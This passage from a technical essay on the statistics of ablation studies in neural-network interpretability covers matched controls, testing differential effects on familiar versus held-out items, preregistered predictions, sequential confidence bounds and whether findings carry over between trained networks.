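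Sometimes an ablation does more damage than the loss of information would explain. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) tests whether a language model relies on information that it broadcasts internally. One model answered 332 of 512 questions correctly. Without the broadcast, an ideal predictor that used only the receiving part's memory would be expected to get 271. The ablated model got between 114 and 117 with zero, mean or resample ablation. Losing the information accounts for a drop of 61 questions, but the actual drop was more than three times as large. The model may use its memory less well than an ideal predictor would, but the gap is still a warning that all three methods can exaggerate the effect of losing the information, even when their results agree.

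It therefore helps to work out beforehand how well the rest of the network should do. If a network that adds modulo 113 has only a complete lookup table left after the ablation, it should score 100% on familiar pairs and about 0.9% on held-out pairs. A familiar score of 60% would mean that the table is incomplete, that it depends on the ablated parts, or that the ablation has damaged it.

Ablating random parts is a weak control because most of them do little. A stricter control is to ablate parts that matter just as much but, according to the claim, have a different function. If the claim is about rule neurons, the obvious choice is the supposed memory neurons, whose ablation should produce the reverse dissociation. This comparison also deals with the problem of scale, because both ablations start from the same margins on the same items. Rescaling therefore can't change which ablation harms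 held-out items more or which harms familiar items more.

A test of a claim about particular memories should include other familiar items as controls. Wei and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to half of the items with 256 copies in two of Hubble's datasets. All three methods also harmed the model's performance on the other half and on withheld items, so none had isolated the chosen memories.

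### Testing the difference

To show that an ablation selectively affects held-out items, a researcher needs to test whether performance drops more on them than on familiar items. A significant drop on held-out items and a nonsignificant one on familiar items are not enough, because the two drops may not differ significantly from each other.

Suppose the drop is 12 points on held-out items and 7 on familiar ones, each with a standard error of 5. The first drop is 2.4 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.02) and the second is 1.4 (p ≈ 0.16). The differential effect is 5 points, with a standard error of √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1. This effect is only 0.7 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.48), so the data provide almost no evidence of selectivity.

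Neuroscientists often make this mistake. *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers, 2011) reviewed 513 articles from leading journals. The error was possible in 157 of them, and 79 contained it at least once. The other 78 tested the difference correctly. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues were convinced that the correct test would have been significant in about a third of the articles with the error.

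Nieuwenhuis and colleagues add that a claim about one brain area requires a direct comparison with the other areas. An ablation study needs the same step. The quantity to test is

(d_H − d_F for the named parts) − (d_H − d_F for the control parts)

If the researcher assigned items to training at random, a permutation test is a natural way to test the differential effect. The researcher shuffles the "familiar" and "held-out" labels many times, recalculates the effect each time, and counts how often it is at least as large as the real one. Related items, such as several questions about one person, should be shuffled as a group because they are not independent. Ranking the named parts among 99 matched random groups gives a second p-value, which can be as low as 1/100.

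### Fixing the prediction in advance

These statistics are misleading if the researcher tries many groups of parts and reports only the best one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans made a dead salmon appear to respond to photographs, because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. Psychologists responded to similar problems partly by registering their predictions before collecting data.

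Bugaud (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a version of this for interpretability called Predict-Intervene-Validate. It has three stages:

1. Predict: derive a prediction from the mechanism, register it, and test it blind on models that played no part in developing it.
2. Intervene: change the proposed mechanism by different amounts, with controls, and report the sizes of the effects.
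3. Validate: check whether the claim still holds after a distribution shift, without adjusting any settings.

Bugaud applied these stages to a claim that a mechanism in Elman networks, a simple type of recurrent network, involves internal dimensions that stay the same whatever the input. On 300 new models, the blind prediction had an AUC-ROC of 0.97. At the threshold set in advance, 97.8% of the positive predictions were right, and they covered 92.0% of the true cases. Altering the mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 attempts, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

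Of 15 candidate hypotheses, 13 failed to meet their registered thresholds. This may be the most reassuring result, since it means the procedure can evidently reject claims. But the test case is narrow. Few researchers could train 300 large language models, and a claim about thousands of such networks differs from a claim about the twelve neurons that carry a rule in one of them.

A registered prediction is also worthless if it cannot fail. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set numerical thresholds before analysing small transformers that track nested brackets. Two of them required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of intervening on single components. The predictions easily passed within one network, but McCann points out that the prediction method was mathematically equivalent to the measurement. A familiar versus held-out test has the same problem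 if a researcher picks neurons by their estimated differential effects and then ablates them on the same items, because a large effect is then almost guaranteed.

The researcher should register what result would count as failure. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, require this of a falsifiable claim, along with a stable causal unit and predictable effects. The researcher should also fix the number of experiments. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) suggests estimating it from a pilot study and registering it with the claim, as clinical trials do. By its analysis, the share of claims that remain undecided is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of experiments, so halving that share takes four times as many.

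### Checking results as they arrive

Researchers often look at early results before deciding whether to continue, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a method that allows for this. The researcher first declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and chooses a score between 0 and 1. The target is the average score over that whole population:

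θ = E[Y(X, I)]

X is a random input, I is a random intervention and Y is the resulting score. If the number of runs n is fixed beforehand, the average in the sample is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the target with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.05, this is 4.3 percentage points. A differential effect is harder to measure, because ablation can change each item's accuracy in either direction and the two groups both add uncertainty. With 1,000 items of each kind, the same type of bound gives a margin of error of about 12 points.

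For researchers who check results as they go, Asiaee replaces the single interval with a sequence of intervals, one after each run. With 95% probability, every interval in the sequence contains the true value, so the researcher can stop at any time. A refined version narrows faster when the scores vary little. For a 13-head circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, it needed 102 samples to establish that the heads restored at least 90% of the model's performance on altered prompts, compared with 1,875 for the simpler version. If the researcher is choosing among 20 circuits, one simple correction is to divide δ by 20.

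A high score can be unimpressive because randomly chosen parts of a network may achieve it too. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee kept a random half of the units in one layer and measured how often the reduced network agreed with the original when both received the same swaps of activations. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 95.4% of the time, easily enough to certify a score of 90%. When the chance was 50%, they agreed only 52.1% of the time, and none of the other ways of choosing units reached 90%. Researchers should therefore specify the type of intervention in the registered prediction and report the result for random parts beside the result for the named ones. Asiaee says the method estimates a score reliably but can't establish that the score captures the mechanism.

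### When results should carry over to other networks

Testing thousands of items in one network gives a precise result for that network only. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five things two networks might share: what a component does, when it develops in training, which layer it is in, how it connects to other components, and where it lies in the space of possible weights.

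Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, in nine training runs of Pythia at each of four model sizes. At all four sizes, these heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, but their positions in the network varied much more. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not what happens without them. Still, the result suggests that a claim about function can hold in a new network even if a claim about location, such as "head 3 in layer 2 does this", fails.

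McCann used one bracket network to predict the effects of ablations in others trained from different random starts, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69. The networks represented the same information in different directions in the residual stream, but rotating one network's activations to match another's made features found in one usable in the other. *FlyHack* (2026), which examines a network modelled on the fly's visual system, also found that circuits varied between trained copies. It recommends stating the type of model, the intervention and the particular trained network for which a claim holds.

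Results can also depend on model size. When *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* swapped hub activations between unrelated prompts for the same stage, the top prediction changed in 110 of 200 cases in a model with eight billion parameters, but in none with four billion and in 10 with 14 billion.

A researcher should therefore use the same procedure to locate the parts again in each network, rather than reuse the neuron indices from the first. Even then, the difference between the effects on familiar and held-out items should carry over only if the new network has a similar balance of rule and memory. In modular addition, that balance depends on the size of the training set and the weight decay. In Hubble, larger models memorised items after fewer repetitions, and models trained on more text memorised the same items less well. Sixteen copies of an item may therefore be enough for one model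 to memorise it well but not for another.

### A short protocol

For the claim that certain parts carry a rule and that the network has a separate memory, a reasonable protocol is:

1. Register the procedure for finding the parts, the ablation method, the number of items and the smallest differential effect, in margins, that would support the claim.
2. Assign items to training at random if possible. Otherwise, search the training data and match the two groups on difficulty. Remove familiar items that a model could guess.
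3. Use half of the familiar items and half of the held-out items to find the parts, and keep the other halves for the test.
4. Ablate the named parts, at least 99 matched random groups and the supposed memory parts, each at several strengths.
5. Report d_F and d_H in both margins and accuracy, with a confidence interval for the differential effect and a comparison with the controls.
6. Repeat the whole procedure in networks trained from other random starts.

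The result counts against the claim if familiar margins fall about as far as held-out ones and the confidence interval excludes the smallest effect registered in step 1. It also counts against the claim if random groups often produce an equally large differential effect. If the interval includes both zero and the registered effect, the test is inconclusive and needs more items.

If ablating the parts lowers familiar and held-out margins equally, the parts may still carry a rule that the network uses for both kinds of item. This weaker claim becomes doubtful if held-out margins fall no further than they do after random ablations, even when the researcher holds later components at their original values.
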